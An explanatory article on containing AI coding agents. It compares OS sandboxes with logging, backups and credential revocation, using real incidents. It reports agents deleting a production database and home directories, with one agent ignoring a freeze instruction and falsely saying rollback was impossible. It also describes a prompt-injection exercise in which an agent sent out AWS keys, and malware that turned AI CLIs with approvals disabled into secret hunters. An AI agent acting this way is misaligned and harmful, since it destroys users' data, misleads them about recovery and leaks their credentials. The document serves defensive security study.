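# Sandboxing compared with undo and logging for AI agents that misbehave

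## What an agent can reach under a user's account, and two ways to limit the harm

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions such as shell commands, file edits and calls to online services. Some agents run on a company's servers. Others, especially those that help programmers write code, run on the user's own computer, and the user starts them from the terminal, where they would otherwise type commands themselves. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, works this way. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that it has access to the user's files, shell and network, and that coding agents would be of limited use without that access.

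An agent with enough access to do useful work also has enough access to do harm. It can misread a request and delete the wrong folder, or pursue its goal in a harmful way that nobody thought to forbid. It can also fall for a prompt injection, which is an instruction that somebody planted in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a file in a code project. People can limit the damage in two ways. They can prevent the harmful action, usually with a sandbox, which is any enforced limit on what a running program can read, write or connect to. Or they can let the agent act, log what it does, and reverse the damage afterwards from a saved copy. How well each works depends heavily on the kind of harm, and the explanation starts with how an operating system decides what a program may do.

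### Whose access the agent has

On Linux, every running program is a process, and every process has a number that identifies the user it belongs to, along with numbers for that user's groups. When one process starts another, the child receives copies of the parent's user and group IDs, according to Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*, the manual page on process identity. The child then normally loads a new program in place of its parent's, but the ID that marks its owner stays the same. So the agent gets the user's ID from the shell (the program that reads typed commands), and each command the agent runs gets it from the agent. This happens by default, and giving the agent less access takes a deliberate step.

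Files have an owner, a group and nine permission bits, and Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)* gives the rule for matching them to a process. If the process's user ID equals the owner's, the first three bits apply. Otherwise, the next three apply if one of the process's groups is the file's group, and the last three apply if not. Each set of three has one bit for reading, one for writing and one for execution. The superuser account, root, bypasses all these checks. The checks compare only IDs and permission bits, so the program's name and the reason for the request have no effect. Any program that a user starts, including an agent, can therefore read a private key that only that user may read, even though other people with accounts on the machine cannot.

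Ordinary user permissions are the access that any program has when it runs under a person's login account. This access extends beyond files. The kernel, the core of the operating system, also uses user IDs to decide which processes may send each other signals, so an agent can shut down the user's other programs. Windows and macOS handle identity somewhat differently, but a program that the user starts on them also gets most of the user's access.

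### What lies within reach

An agent running under a programmer's account can reach a lot. VirtusLab, a software company that compared sandboxing tools for coding agents, lists SSH keys, cloud tokens, browser profiles and credential helpers among the things an agent can read or use. SSH keys are small files, usually in a hidden folder of the home directory, that let their holder log in to other machines. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, written by the chip maker's in-house team of attackers, calls that folder a major target. A credential helper is a program that supplies a stored login on request, so an agent can use the login without finding the secret itself.

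Cloud credentials are often no better hidden. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, says in its documentation that its command-line tool's credentials file is plaintext. The tool also accepts credentials from environment variables, settings that a process passes on to the programs it starts. An agent launched from a shell with these variables set starts with the keys already in its memory. Project folders also hold secrets. NVIDIA points to .env files, which often contain access tokens and often sit in the folder where the agent works, so confining the agent to its project does not keep it from reading them.

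Whether an agent can reach browser sessions is less settled. A website recognises a logged-in user by a cookie, a small piece of data stored by the browser, and anyone who copies it can often use the account without a password. Help Net Security's *To counter cookie theft, Chrome ships device-bound session credentials* (2026) notes that malicious software on a machine can read the files and memory where browsers store cookies. However, browser makers have added protection beyond file permissions. Google's *Improving the security of Chrome cookies on Windows* (2024) explains that the standard Windows mechanism protected cookies from other users of the machine but not from programs running as the logged-in user. Since version 127, Chrome on Windows has therefore tied the encryption to the application's identity, so another program must gain system privileges or inject code into Chrome to read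 the cookies. Chrome uses the system's keychain on macOS and a wallet provided by the desktop on Linux. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) announced that Chrome 146 on Windows would also bind login sessions to a key in the machine's security hardware. This is aimed at thieves who move a session to another computer, not at an agent that uses the browser on the user's own machine.

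An agent can also reach local services. Programmers run databases and test servers that accept connections from the same machine, sometimes without a password, because they assume only their own software can connect. The agent runs as their own software, so it can connect too. The usual set-up also allows outward connections, and VirtusLab observes that an agent's traffic looks like normal developer activity from outside.

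An agent can also plant commands that run with the user's permissions after its session has ended. It can put them in the startup files that the shell runs each time a terminal opens, or in hooks, the small scripts that version-control systems run when a programmer saves or merges work. VirtusLab points out that the delay makes such a change hard to trace back to the agent, and that changes to files outside version control tend to escape both review and rollback.

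This arrangement violates principles that are about fifty years old. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to keep a program from passing data to anyone but its caller. Forbidding it to call any other program would work, but he judged that impractical and proposed a weaker rule, that a confined program may call only programs that are trustworthy or also confined. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out the principle of least privilege, that every program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They also argued that access should be off by default, with a list of what is permitted. A mistake in such a list causes a refusal, which somebody soon notices, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions allows access that should have been blocked and may go unnoticed in normal use.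 *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) argues that coding agents routinely reverse that default, since they inherit file, credential and network access on installation and then treat untrusted text as harmless data.

### Instructions, approval prompts and enforced limits

A user can tell an agent never to touch anything outside the project folder. This makes the language model less likely to issue a command that does so, but the user ID and permission bits stay the same, so the command still works if the model issues it. Anthropic says that its own training and filtering likewise shape what an agent tends to do but don't limit what it could do. The tendency can be strong, though it protects less well against an attacker who can keep trying. In a test of resistance to prompt injection by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about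 0.1% of the time on a single attempt. With 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses, the figure rose to between 5% and 6%.

With an approval prompt, the agent's program shows the user a command and waits for a yes before running it. In Anthropic's usage data, users approved roughly 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Even a user who reads every prompt carefully is reviewing only the command that the agent's program launches. NVIDIA explains that once control passes to a subprocess, the application can neither see nor control what happens next. A user who approves "run the tests" therefore approves whatever the test files contain, and the agent may have just written those files. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a paper on the security of coding agents, also warns that the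 command or files that finally run can differ from the ones the user approved.

A limit enforced by the operating system takes effect when a process tries to open a file or a connection, and it applies to the agent and all processes descended from it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes this property in Claude Code's sandbox, which covers any script or program that a command starts. The sandbox applies Lampson's rule about called programs. Such limits range from a list of allowed folders and hosts, through a separate login account for the agent, to containers, which give the agent its own view of the system, and virtual machines, which give it a whole simulated computer. VirtusLab's practical argument for all of them is that people can check the barrier but not every action an agent takes.

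However, the barrier allows or blocks an action regardless of who requested it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding* points out that fixed permissions cannot distinguish a developer's request from one that an attacker planted, and that permissions tight enough to be safe may stop the agent from finishing its task. If the job requires write access to a repository, the agent can also use that access to carry out a planted instruction. This is the main reason for using the alternative, which is to repair damage afterwards.

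### Prevention, recovery and two kinds of harm

Prevention stops a harmful action from taking effect. Recovery deals with the harm afterward, through undo or compensation. Undo restores the earlier state, as when a user returns a folder to the way it was in last night's snapshot (a saved copy of a file system's, database's or agent's state). Compensation doesn't restore the earlier state but offsets the first action with a second one, such as a refund after a mistaken payment or a new key in place of a stolen one. A log records what the agent did. By itself it doesn't stop or reverse anything, but without one the user may never learn that there is something to reverse.

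The other distinction is between integrity, which is protection of data against unwanted change or deletion, and confidentiality, which is protection against unwanted reading or disclosure. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished the unauthorised release of information from its unauthorised modification, and noted that an intruder can modify data without seeing it. An intruder can also read data without modifying it. If a program copies a key, nothing on the disk changes, and restoring yesterday's snapshot does not take the key back from the thief. Some defences protect only one of the two properties. The *FAQ* for jai, a Linux sandboxing tool from Stanford, says that jai's lighter mode sends changes to the home directory to a separate layer, which protects integrity, but still lets the agent read the user's files.

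Disclosure is also harder to notice. Lampson observed that a program that computes the wrong answer leaves its customer with evidence of the failure, whereas one that leaks the customer's data generally leaves none. Saltzer and Schroeder considered whether a reliable record of breaches, which they called "compromise recording", could replace more elaborate prevention. They suggested it might work for a military plan, since a commander who knows that the enemy has the plan can draw up another. They reported that computer systems seldom used the method, because discovery is difficult to guarantee and a clever attacker can undo the recorded signs of tampering.

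Both objections apply to agents. An agent has permission to edit a log kept in the user's home directory. Even an unaltered log may not reveal the harm. Anthropic notes that when poisoned input steers an agent into sending data out, the log shows a successful, authorised call. In VirtusLab's comparison of nineteen tools, auditing was the biggest gap, and only one tool offered a complete trail of file and network activity out of the box.

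### Four test actions with no defence in place

Four actions show most of these differences: deleting files outside the project, reading a credential file, sending data to an unknown host, and using the user's own credential to delete a record in an online service. An agent with ordinary user permissions and no sandbox, log or snapshot can do all four.

Suppose the agent tries to clear out a build folder but runs its delete command on the parent folder instead. The files belong to the user, and the agent runs under the user's account, so the kernel allows the deletion. A shell delete command normally bypasses the desktop's trash folder, so the user can't recover the files from there. This is damage to integrity, and a backup would restore the files as they were when it was last made.

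When an agent reads a credential file, the file doesn't change, but its contents enter the language model's input. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the contents have then left the machine, though they have gone to a company the user chose to deal with. Most of the danger lies in what the agent does with the key afterwards, which restoring a snapshot can't prevent or undo. The remedy is compensation, in this case replacing the key, which depends on somebody knowing that the agent read it.

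A connection to an unknown host opens like any other, so when the agent sends data there, a copy ends up on a stranger's computer. A log might later show an investigator where and when the data went, but it does not retrieve the copy. An ordinary data theft involves both reading and sending, and a defence against only one of them is fragile. Anthropic argues for limiting both file and network access because an agent with an open network could send out SSH keys, while an agent with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

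To delete the record in the online service, the agent presents a valid credential, and the service carries out the deletion as if the user had ordered it. This is harm to integrity, so undo is possible in principle, but the user's own backups can't help because the record was never on the user's disk. The deletion is an external effect, meaning a change or disclosure outside the system that holds the snapshot, so recovery depends on what the service keeps. Local prevention is also less effective here, since the agent may need to contact that service for legitimate work. The remaining option is to give the agent a credential with fewer permissions. Anthropic observes that an agent with read-only access to a database is safe to use far more widely than one that can write to a live system.

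### A simple model of expected loss

A little arithmetic shows how far a good log and a good backup can stand in for a barrier. The formula below is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers:

expected loss = p(1 − b)(1 − dr)L

Here p is the chance that the agent attempts something harmful, b the share of such attempts that prevention blocks, d the chance that somebody detects the harm in time, r the share of the loss that recovery can then restore, and L the loss if the harm is neither blocked nor reversed. Anthropic similarly splits an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do, which correspond to p and L. The two brackets between them represent the defences. Recovery enters as the product dr because a user who does not know that anything is missing will not restore it from a backup.

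Let p be 0.01 and L be 10,000, so that with no defence the average loss is 100.

| Case | b | d | r | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, good log and backup | 0 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 14.5 |
| Deletion, same backup, poor log | 0 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 71.5 |
| Deletion, sandbox with good log and backup | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.45 |
| Disclosure, perfect log | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Disclosure, sandbox | 0.9 | any | 0 | 10 |

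For deletions, the good log and backup together reduce the loss as much as a sandbox that blocks 85.5% of attempts, so someone who finds sandboxes a nuisance could reasonably use them instead. For disclosures, r is zero, so the log makes no difference. The loss stays at 100 for any value of d unless b increases.

Setting r to zero is right for private letters or source code, which nobody can make secret again. For a stolen key, r is well above zero if the owner replaces the key before the thief uses it, because that prevents most of the loss. Detecting the theft early is therefore worthwhile, but Lampson's remark about leaks suggests that d will be low in those cases.

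The model leaves out the cost of restoring and the work that blocking keeps the agent from finishing. If each restoration took 500 worth of somebody's time, the average loss in the first deletion case would rise from 14.5 to 19. A more serious problem is that the model treats r as a fixed property of the backup, when the agent may destroy the backup in the same session. Under ordinary user permissions, the agent can delete a backup on any drive that the user can write to. If one deletion in five also destroyed the backup, the average loss in the first case would rise from 14.5 to 31.6.

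## Three deletions and what could be restored

Coding agents have deleted data that their users wanted to keep, and some users recovered much more of it than others. Jason Lemkin, whose agent deleted a live database in July 2025, got the data back. Sebastien Guillemot lost his home directory in August 2026 and recovered most of it. A developer whom the agent addressed as Craig reported in September 2026 that 48,218 files were gone, and there is no sign that he recovered any of them. How much each user recovered depended mostly on where the other copies were and whether the agent could reach them, and little on the agent's mistake.

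### Lemkin's database

Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who start software companies, was building a web app on Replit, a service that hosts everything such an app needs, including the agent that writes the code. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), he had told the agent not to change any code without permission, but it deleted his production database, the one with the live data. The database held business executives' contact details, and Lemkin kept it within Replit along with the app, according to a Fast Company article quoted in Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The agent ignored an instruction but didn't get past any enforced limit, because none protected the live data.

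The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version and that rollback did not cover databases. Lemkin wrote the next day that the rollback had worked, though Fortune (2025) describes him as recovering the data manually. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Replit's spokesperson, Patrick Purvis, credited the service's checkpoints (saved states of a project) with the recovery and said the agent had hallucinated that a restore was impossible. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. But according to SaaStr, the agent had no access to the documentation on backups. Replit has since made the agent search that documentation before it answers.

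Another company probably held the copy. Neon, which supplied the databases for Replit apps, says it tracks every change to the data and keeps the history, typically for up to seven days. Deleting rows adds a change to that history and leaves the earlier ones in place. If Lemkin's database worked this way, the agent could empty it but could not erase its history with any ordinary database command.

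### What Replit saves now

Replit has since presented this kind of reversibility as its main answer to agents' mistakes. Brewster and Chávez, in *Inside Replit’s Snapshot Engine*, describe a combination of instant file-system forks, versioned databases and isolated sandboxes. A fork is a copy that can change independently of the original. An agent can try something risky on the fork, and if it goes badly, Replit discards the fork and the original is unaffected.

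Users access the system through checkpoints. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, the agent creates one when it finishes a feature, after testing a set of changes, and before trying to fix a critical error. Each checkpoint holds the project's files, installed packages and configuration, the conversation with the agent, and the database contents. After rolling back, a user can roll forward again until new changes turn the later checkpoints into a separate branch.

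Neon explains how a user can inspect an old checkpoint without changing the live database. If the checkpoint is three days old, Replit asks Neon for a branch of the database at that exact time, and Neon creates one that points to the old state, without copying all the data. Neon then starts a temporary server for the branch, and Replit loads the code from the same moment. Anything the preview writes goes to the branch.

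According to SaaStr, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, also announced a preventive measure within 72 hours of the trouble. Every app now has one database for development and another for production, and the agent cannot modify the production one. The agent can still affect production indirectly, because when the user publishes the app, Replit applies to production whatever structural changes the user and agent made in development, including deleted columns and tables. Publishing could therefore delete live data from a column that the agent removed in development a week earlier.

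The separation also changed how an owner recovers live data. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, a checkpoint rollback now never changes the production database. The owner has to restore it to a chosen point in time, and Replit keeps seven days of history on the cheaper Core plan. A restore covers the whole database and, Replit warns, can replace newer data. If the agent deletes a table on Monday and nobody notices until Wednesday, restoring Monday's state may erase two days of good records, unless someone can copy the missing table from a separate branch. A log helps a lot here because it can show when the deletion happened, so the owner can restore to the moment just before it.

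### Guillemot's home directory

Guillemot had no such history behind his files. His agents kept leaving gigabytes of data in /tmp, the folder Linux programs use for temporary files, so he asked Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's models, to give each agent a part of /tmp that would clear itself. According to Guillemot (2026), in *Bad news*, Fable wrote a script and, after he complained that it was over-complicated, started an unrequested adversarial review of the design. The review triggered Anthropic's safety classifier twice, and the session dropped to the model Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8.

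Opus 4.8 then spotted a real hazard. A symbolic link in /tmp, which is a file that points to another location, could lead a deletion to data elsewhere on the disk. The model wrote a delete script that was supposed to refuse anything outside /tmp, and tested the refusal by running the script on Guillemot's home directory. Guillemot says only that the script didn't work. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that the check did identify the home directory as dangerous, but the test's cleanup step reused the same variable name and deleted the directory. On either account, the test used real data when an empty dummy folder would have been enough. Tom's Hardware also suggests that Fable might have caught the error if the session had not dropped to a weaker model, which is plausible but untested.

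Guillemot stopped the process too late. By his account, all that remained on the machine was the junk in /tmp that he had wanted to delete and the logs of his sessions with the agents. He first posted that everything was gone, but many of the files were on GitHub, a service that stores copies of code projects on its own servers. Pieces of others survived in git (the version-control program that GitHub is built around), in worktrees (extra working copies of a git project), in the package manager Nix, and in /tmp and the session logs. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, put these together with fragments from the disk. Tom's Hardware reports that he got most of the data back and that he had no daily backup.

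A coding agent's session logs record the text of the files it read or wrote, so they can serve as a backup, although nobody designed them as one. Willison (2026), a programmer, lost a feature when his computer crashed and found the code in Claude Code's logs. After Claude Code deleted some of his notes through a symbolic link, rikk3rt, in *Show HN*, released a tool that extracts files from the logs. It can recover only files that the agent read or wrote, sometimes in an earlier version, and a commenter pointed out that Claude Code deletes its logs after 30 days by default.

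Fragments on a disk are even less dependable. When a program deletes a file, the operating system can signal to a solid-state drive that the space is free, and the drive may then erase it. The CyberSec Guru, a small site, describes a user whose recovery software could list the names of the deleted files but found only zeros in place of their contents. Nobody has confirmed this account. Guillemot's recovery therefore depended a lot on luck and on programmers' habit of leaving copies of their code in different places.

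### The report of 48,218 lost files

The third case comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, and nobody has independently verified it. The developer was using Claude Code on Windows to repair software that analyses historical stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, he told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repairs worked. The eleventh required a new "mirror" (a copy of the working files for testing), and the agent wrote a script to clear out the old one.

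The old mirror contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that lead to other folders. These junctions led back to the live files. The script included a precaution against following symbolic links, but a junction isn't quite the same thing, as Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* explains, so the script went through the junctions and deleted live files. It deleted 55,550 files, including the 7,332 it was meant to delete. The other 48,218 are the figure in the headlines. The run took 103 seconds, or about 540 files a second, so a user watching the screen would have had little chance to save much.

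The project also had a git repository, where most programmers would look first. Git keeps its data in a hidden folder inside the project. The "objects" part of that folder holds the contents of every saved version, "refs" records which version each branch has reached, and "logs" records how the branches moved. The script deleted all three. The index, git's list of tracked files, survived with 7,221 paths, but the contents they referred to no longer existed.

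Claude Code's own undo command, /rewind, wouldn't have helped. It restores files that the agent changed with its editing tools but doesn't cover changes made by shell commands, according to *Make AI More Accurate, or Make Mistakes Cheaper*, a survey of undo features in coding tools. This is a serious gap, since a shell command can delete thousands of files at once. The developer admitted that he "was not properly using GitHub or another method for immediate corrections", according to an archived copy of the post quoted in TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*.

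### What recovery depended on

To get the data back, an owner needs a recent copy that the agent could not alter and someone who knows how to restore it. If even one of these conditions is not met, the owner may recover nothing.

Sometimes no copy exists. In *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, denseflux (2026), who had no backup, complained to the hosting company Railway. The company's support bot replied that Railway could not restore data after actions by the user, including those an agent took on the user's behalf. The bot also said that the user's cheap plan had included backups all along, which the user disputed. Lemkin, by contrast, had a good copy but nearly gave up on it because the agent told him it was gone. An agent's statement about what can be restored needs checking, ideally against the provider's documentation.

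Restoring from a backup loses at least the changes made since it ran. If backups run every 24 hours and a deletion is equally likely at any moment, that is 12 hours of changes on average. Backups can also stop without anyone noticing, and rikk3rt's had not run for a month. Git protects only what somebody has committed (saved as a version), and people don't commit every few minutes. Some coding tools therefore commit automatically. According to *Make AI More Accurate, or Make Mistakes Cheaper*, Aider does so after every edit and Cline after every tool use. However, one Cline user ended up with a 262 GB file of stored history.

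Recent copies still don't help if the agent can destroy them too. A git repository inside the project is an ordinary folder that belongs to the user, so any command that can delete the project can also delete its history. Git's own commands can do similar damage. In *How I recovered code that Claude lost*, buildersitch describes an agent that made a backup branch before rewriting a project's history. The rewrite ran on the whole repository, including the backup branch, and left 7 commits where the agent expected about 32. buildersitch recovered the code from session logs. Snapshots on a server can also be deleted. In *Claude Code deletes developers’ production setup, including its database and snapshots*, NewMaxx (2026) shared a headline about the loss of two and a half years of records.

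A copy is safer if changing it takes a login or permission that the agent doesn't have. For example, deleting a project's folder on the user's computer sends nothing to GitHub, so the copy there stays intact. But if the agent can use the user's stored login, it could overwrite the remote branches too. GitHub can block such overwriting, but someone has to turn that setting on, and the agent must not be able to turn it off.

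### What a write limit would have stopped

Suppose the operating system had let Guillemot's agent write only to its project folder and /tmp, using a sandbox such as Claude Code's permission-based one. The kernel would have refused to delete the rest of his home directory, whatever mistakes the script contained. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, whom Willison quotes, looked into a handful of reports that another model, GPT-5.6, had deleted files unexpectedly. In the most common case, the user had given Codex full access with no sandbox, and the model deleted the home directory while trying to set up a temporary one.

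Whether a limit on file writes would have protected the 48,218 files depends on which folders the agent was allowed to write to. If it could write only to the mirror, a limit that checks a file's real location would have blocked every deletion on the far side of a junction. If the mirror and the live files were in the same writable project folder, the limit would have allowed every deletion. No limit on file writes would have protected Lemkin's data, because the agent reached it through a database. Replit's separate production database provides the equivalent protection in that case.

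However, write limits of this kind don't protect the files that the agent is supposed to edit. On Linux, creating a file and deleting one both require write permission on the folder that contains it, so an agent that can add a source file to a folder can normally delete the others in it. An agent can also ruin a file without deleting it by saving an empty version over it, which the operating system handles like any other edit. A stricter sandbox could make particular files read-only, including git's stored history, but then the agent couldn't change those files or commit its own work. The files it works on have to be recoverable, either from commits that the user pushes to another machine or from a file system such as YoloFS, which records each change as the agent makes it.

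## Stolen credentials: harm that a backup cannot reverse

In February 2026, Anthropic tested whether an outsider could steal a cloud credential by persuading an employee to give Claude Code a malicious prompt. A researcher emailed a colleague what looked like an ordinary request for help, with a prompt to paste into the agent. The prompt read like routine set-up work, but one step told the agent to read the file that holds the user's AWS keys and send its contents to an outside address. The employee ran it. Anthropic then repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent out the credentials 24 times.

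The result comes from a single prompt, so it doesn't measure how often Claude would do this in general. But an attacker needs only one prompt that works, and can send it to every employee in a company.

Anthropic's training and classifiers (models that screen an agent's inputs and actions) rely largely on whether an action fits what the user wants. In most prompt injections, the planted instruction conflicts with the user's request, which a classifier can detect. In this exercise, the user had pasted in the instruction, so there was no conflict. Anthropic adds that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same. That may be overstated, since a careful contractor might ask why a set-up task needs to send keys to a stranger, but plenty of people would not ask.

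Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and the network work in this situation, because they apply no matter who gave the instruction. A file limit that covered the AWS folder would have left the agent with nothing to send. A network limit would have let the key into the model's input but stopped it from reaching the attacker. However, the network limit works only if the attacker's address is not on the allowlist, and an attacker can choose an address that programmers need every day.

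### The malicious Nx packages

In August 2025, attackers stole credentials from users of Nx, a tool for building software projects that is installed about six million times a week. According to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account of the attack, they first stole the token the team used to publish its packages on npm, the registry for JavaScript code. They then published malicious versions of Nx that, when installed, ran a script that collected credentials and uploaded them to a new public repository in the victim's own GitHub account. Programmers usually need access to GitHub, and a network limit that allowed it would have let the upload through unless it also restricted what the script could do there.

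The script also looked for three AI command-line tools (Claude Code, Google's Gemini and Amazon's Q) and ran them with their approval prompts turned off to search for files that might hold secrets.

GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity attack inside the credential leak* (2025) counted 2,349 distinct leaked secrets in 1,079 repositories, and about half of the secrets still worked when the company checked. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reported that over 1,700 users had secrets leaked publicly.

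The AI tools contributed little to the theft. Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets among the more than 20,000 files that leaked through the AI search, while the script's ordinary code took most of the credentials directly. Almost a quarter of the Claude runs ended in a refusal, and a similar share of the Gemini runs failed because that tool is restricted to the project folder by default, a small success for file limits. GitGuardian found that only 95 of 366 targeted systems produced the requested list of files. The incident is therefore good evidence about what happens after credentials are stolen, but weak evidence about how readily agents steal them.

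A sandbox around the agent would have protected only some of these victims. If the agent had installed the package, the sandbox would have restricted the script too. But if the programmer installed it from an ordinary terminal, or an editor plug-in fetched it, the script ran outside the sandbox, with the user's normal permissions.

### How long containment took

The packages disappeared within hours, but most of the stolen GitHub tokens worked for days. The publication and removal times below come from Nx's security advisory, which is preserved in Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-cxm3-wv7p-598c*. The time GitHub hid the repositories comes from Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise*. Wiz measured how many tokens still worked.

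| Event | Date and time (UTC) | Time since first publication |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers publish the first malicious packages | 26 August, 22:32 | 0 |
| npm no longer carries the main packages | 27 August, 02:44 | 4 h 12 min |
| GitHub hides the leaked repositories | 27 August, 09:05 | 10 h 33 min |
| npm no longer carries the last two packages | 27 August, 10:20 | 11 h 48 min |
| Almost 90% of leaked GitHub tokens still work | 28 August, morning | over 1 day |
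| Almost 80% still work | 29 August, evening | about 3 days |
| About 5% still work, after GitHub cancels tokens in bulk | by 30 August, evening | about 4 days |

Hiding a repository doesn't revoke the tokens in it. After the malicious packages and the leaked repositories were gone, the attackers began a second phase, according to SecurityWeek, using stolen GitHub tokens to make their victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted over 6,700 such repositories from at least 480 accounts. GitGuardian counted 10,767 and found 82,901 more secrets in them, of which 11,168 were valid. The first phase had started from one stolen publishing token and exposed a couple of thousand secrets.

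The second phase also exposed private source code, which GitHub could hide again but nobody could revoke.

### What the logs could and could not do

Logs helped some victims find out what they had lost. The advisory told users to check their GitHub audit log for a new repository with the distinctive name the attackers used. Where the AI search had worked, it left a list of the files the malware had probably read on the victim's disk. GitHub's support staff could supply the contents of a deleted repository, and the Nx team offered to explain how to decode them. With these records, a victim could work out which keys to replace first.

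The leaked repositories were easy to miss, though. GitHub often removed them during its clean-up before their owners had seen them. Many were in employees' own accounts, outside their companies' logs. The Nx team posted warnings in the repositories, but these often failed to reach the people responsible for security. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations, and the vast majority said its message was the first sign that they were affected.

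A bigger problem is that the theft can look like any other successful, authorised call in the log. Anthropic holds that an investigator then has no later signal to find. A log entry usually records the account, the operation, the destination and whether the call succeeded, and all of these can be the same whether the user or an attacker wanted the call. GitHub's log of the Nx theft recorded users creating repositories in their own accounts, which programmers do all the time. Victims could search for the theft because the attackers reused an odd repository name.

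However, Anthropic's point is too strong for its own exercise. A log of file and network activity would have shown a read of the AWS credentials file followed by an upload to an unfamiliar address, which would have given a reviewer good reason to investigate. The point holds better when the agent regularly uses both the data and the destination. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect the material an agent fetches before the model reads it, although this slows the agent and misses some attacks.

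Another option is to plant a decoy key that no legitimate program uses, so that any attempt to use it is suspicious, however ordinary the call looks. GitGuardian recommends putting such keys in private repositories. In a small test described in nelson.cloud's *Publishing fake AWS API keys on my site*, the first alert came about two minutes after the decoy went online. A decoy works only if the thief tries it, and it doesn't help against a thief who wants documents.

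### Replacing a key is compensation

Replacing a stolen key would not count as restoring the earlier state under any formal test. It stops the thief's copy from working but does not undo what the thief has already done with it, so it is important to replace the key quickly.

In a test by the security company Clutch Security, reported in Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024), attackers used AWS keys within minutes of the keys being posted on GitHub and Docker Hub. Keys on some other sites lasted several hours, and keys on GitLab, Stack Overflow and Reddit lasted between one and five days. A contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center also saw attempts within minutes of posting keys on GitHub, but almost all came from a single company, and not everyone who tries a leaked key is a thief. Both tests used keys that anybody could find, whereas a thief who receives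 a key privately might use it at once or keep it for months.

In an invented example, an agent reads a key and sends it out at minute 0. The thief first uses it at minute 2, an alert reaches the owner at minute 10, and the owner revokes the key at minute 30. The thief has had access for 28 minutes, 20 of them after the alert. If a program had revoked the key as soon as the alert fired, the thief would have had access for 8 minutes.

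The amount of loss the owner avoids by revoking the credentials depends on when the damage happens. If the thief would have run expensive computing jobs at a steady rate for a full day, stopping them after 28 minutes prevents about 98% of the cost. If the thief spends the first ten minutes copying the customer database, revoking the credentials at minute 30 prevents almost none of the damage.

An intruder can do a lot in 28 minutes. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes someone who found a company's AWS key in public storage in November 2025 and had administrator access eight minutes later. At that pace, the thief who starts at minute 2 would have administrator access at minute 10, just as the alert arrives. The real intruder also created new keys for existing users, set up a new administrator account, and used 19 identities in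 all. Revoking the first key would not have affected the new ones.

After a credential is stolen, the owner has to cancel it, then search the log for every key and account created since the theft and cancel those too. The owner can also shut down servers that the thief started and restore deleted records from a backup that the thief could not reach. If the thief copied personal data, the owner can do little except warn the people concerned.

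Many owners never revoke a leaked key. On 10 August 2026, Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* retested 10,616 AWS keys that had leaked publicly over the previous four years, and 88% still worked. The median working key was five years old, and its owner had never replaced it. Techzine adds that AWS had already flagged 929 of the working keys as compromised, some of them more than three years earlier. AWS warns customers about exposed keys and can restrict what a flagged key may do, so a key that still logs in may not have its full permissions. Restricting a key avoids the immediate disruption that cancelling it could cause, but AWS leaves replacement to the customer, so an alert does not guarantee that the key will be revoked promptly.

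### Short-lived and narrow credentials

One reply is that stolen credentials do much less harm if they expire soon and grant very little access. Expiry works even if nobody notices the theft.

A rough calculation shows how much expiry can help. It assumes that the agent reads a token at a random moment in the token's life and that the thief again needs two minutes to start using it. The table gives the thief's average access in minutes, counting a token that expires before the thief can use it as zero.

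| Credential | Owner revokes at minute 30 | Nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| Key with no expiry | 28 | no limit |
| 60-minute token | 20.5 | 28 |
| 15-minute token | 5.6 | 5.6 |

A one-hour token is only moderately better than a permanent key if the owner is alert, but far better if the owner is inattentive. Most of the GitHub tokens stolen in the Nx theft kept working for about three days. One-hour tokens would have given the attackers half an hour on average, and at most 58 minutes.

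However, the table assumes that access ends when the token stops working, and a capable thief can prevent that. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes an attack on one company affected by the Nx theft. On the first day, the attackers used a developer's stolen GitHub token. On the third, they used the company's automated release system to get AWS tokens. These were short-lived, as the advice recommends, but their role had permission to create administrators. The attackers had full control of the AWS account less than 72 hours after the theft. They took stored files, shut down production servers and databases, and made the company's internal code public. The company detected them three days after the first compromise and quickly removed their access.

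Google Cloud still recommends short-lived, narrow tokens. It says a narrower GitHub token would have limited how far the attackers could go, and that removing the role's permission to create administrators would have greatly delayed or blocked them. The breadth of the permissions therefore mattered more in this case than the tokens' lifetime. Short lifetimes also protect less while the attacker still controls the agent, because the agent can read the next token when the old one expires.

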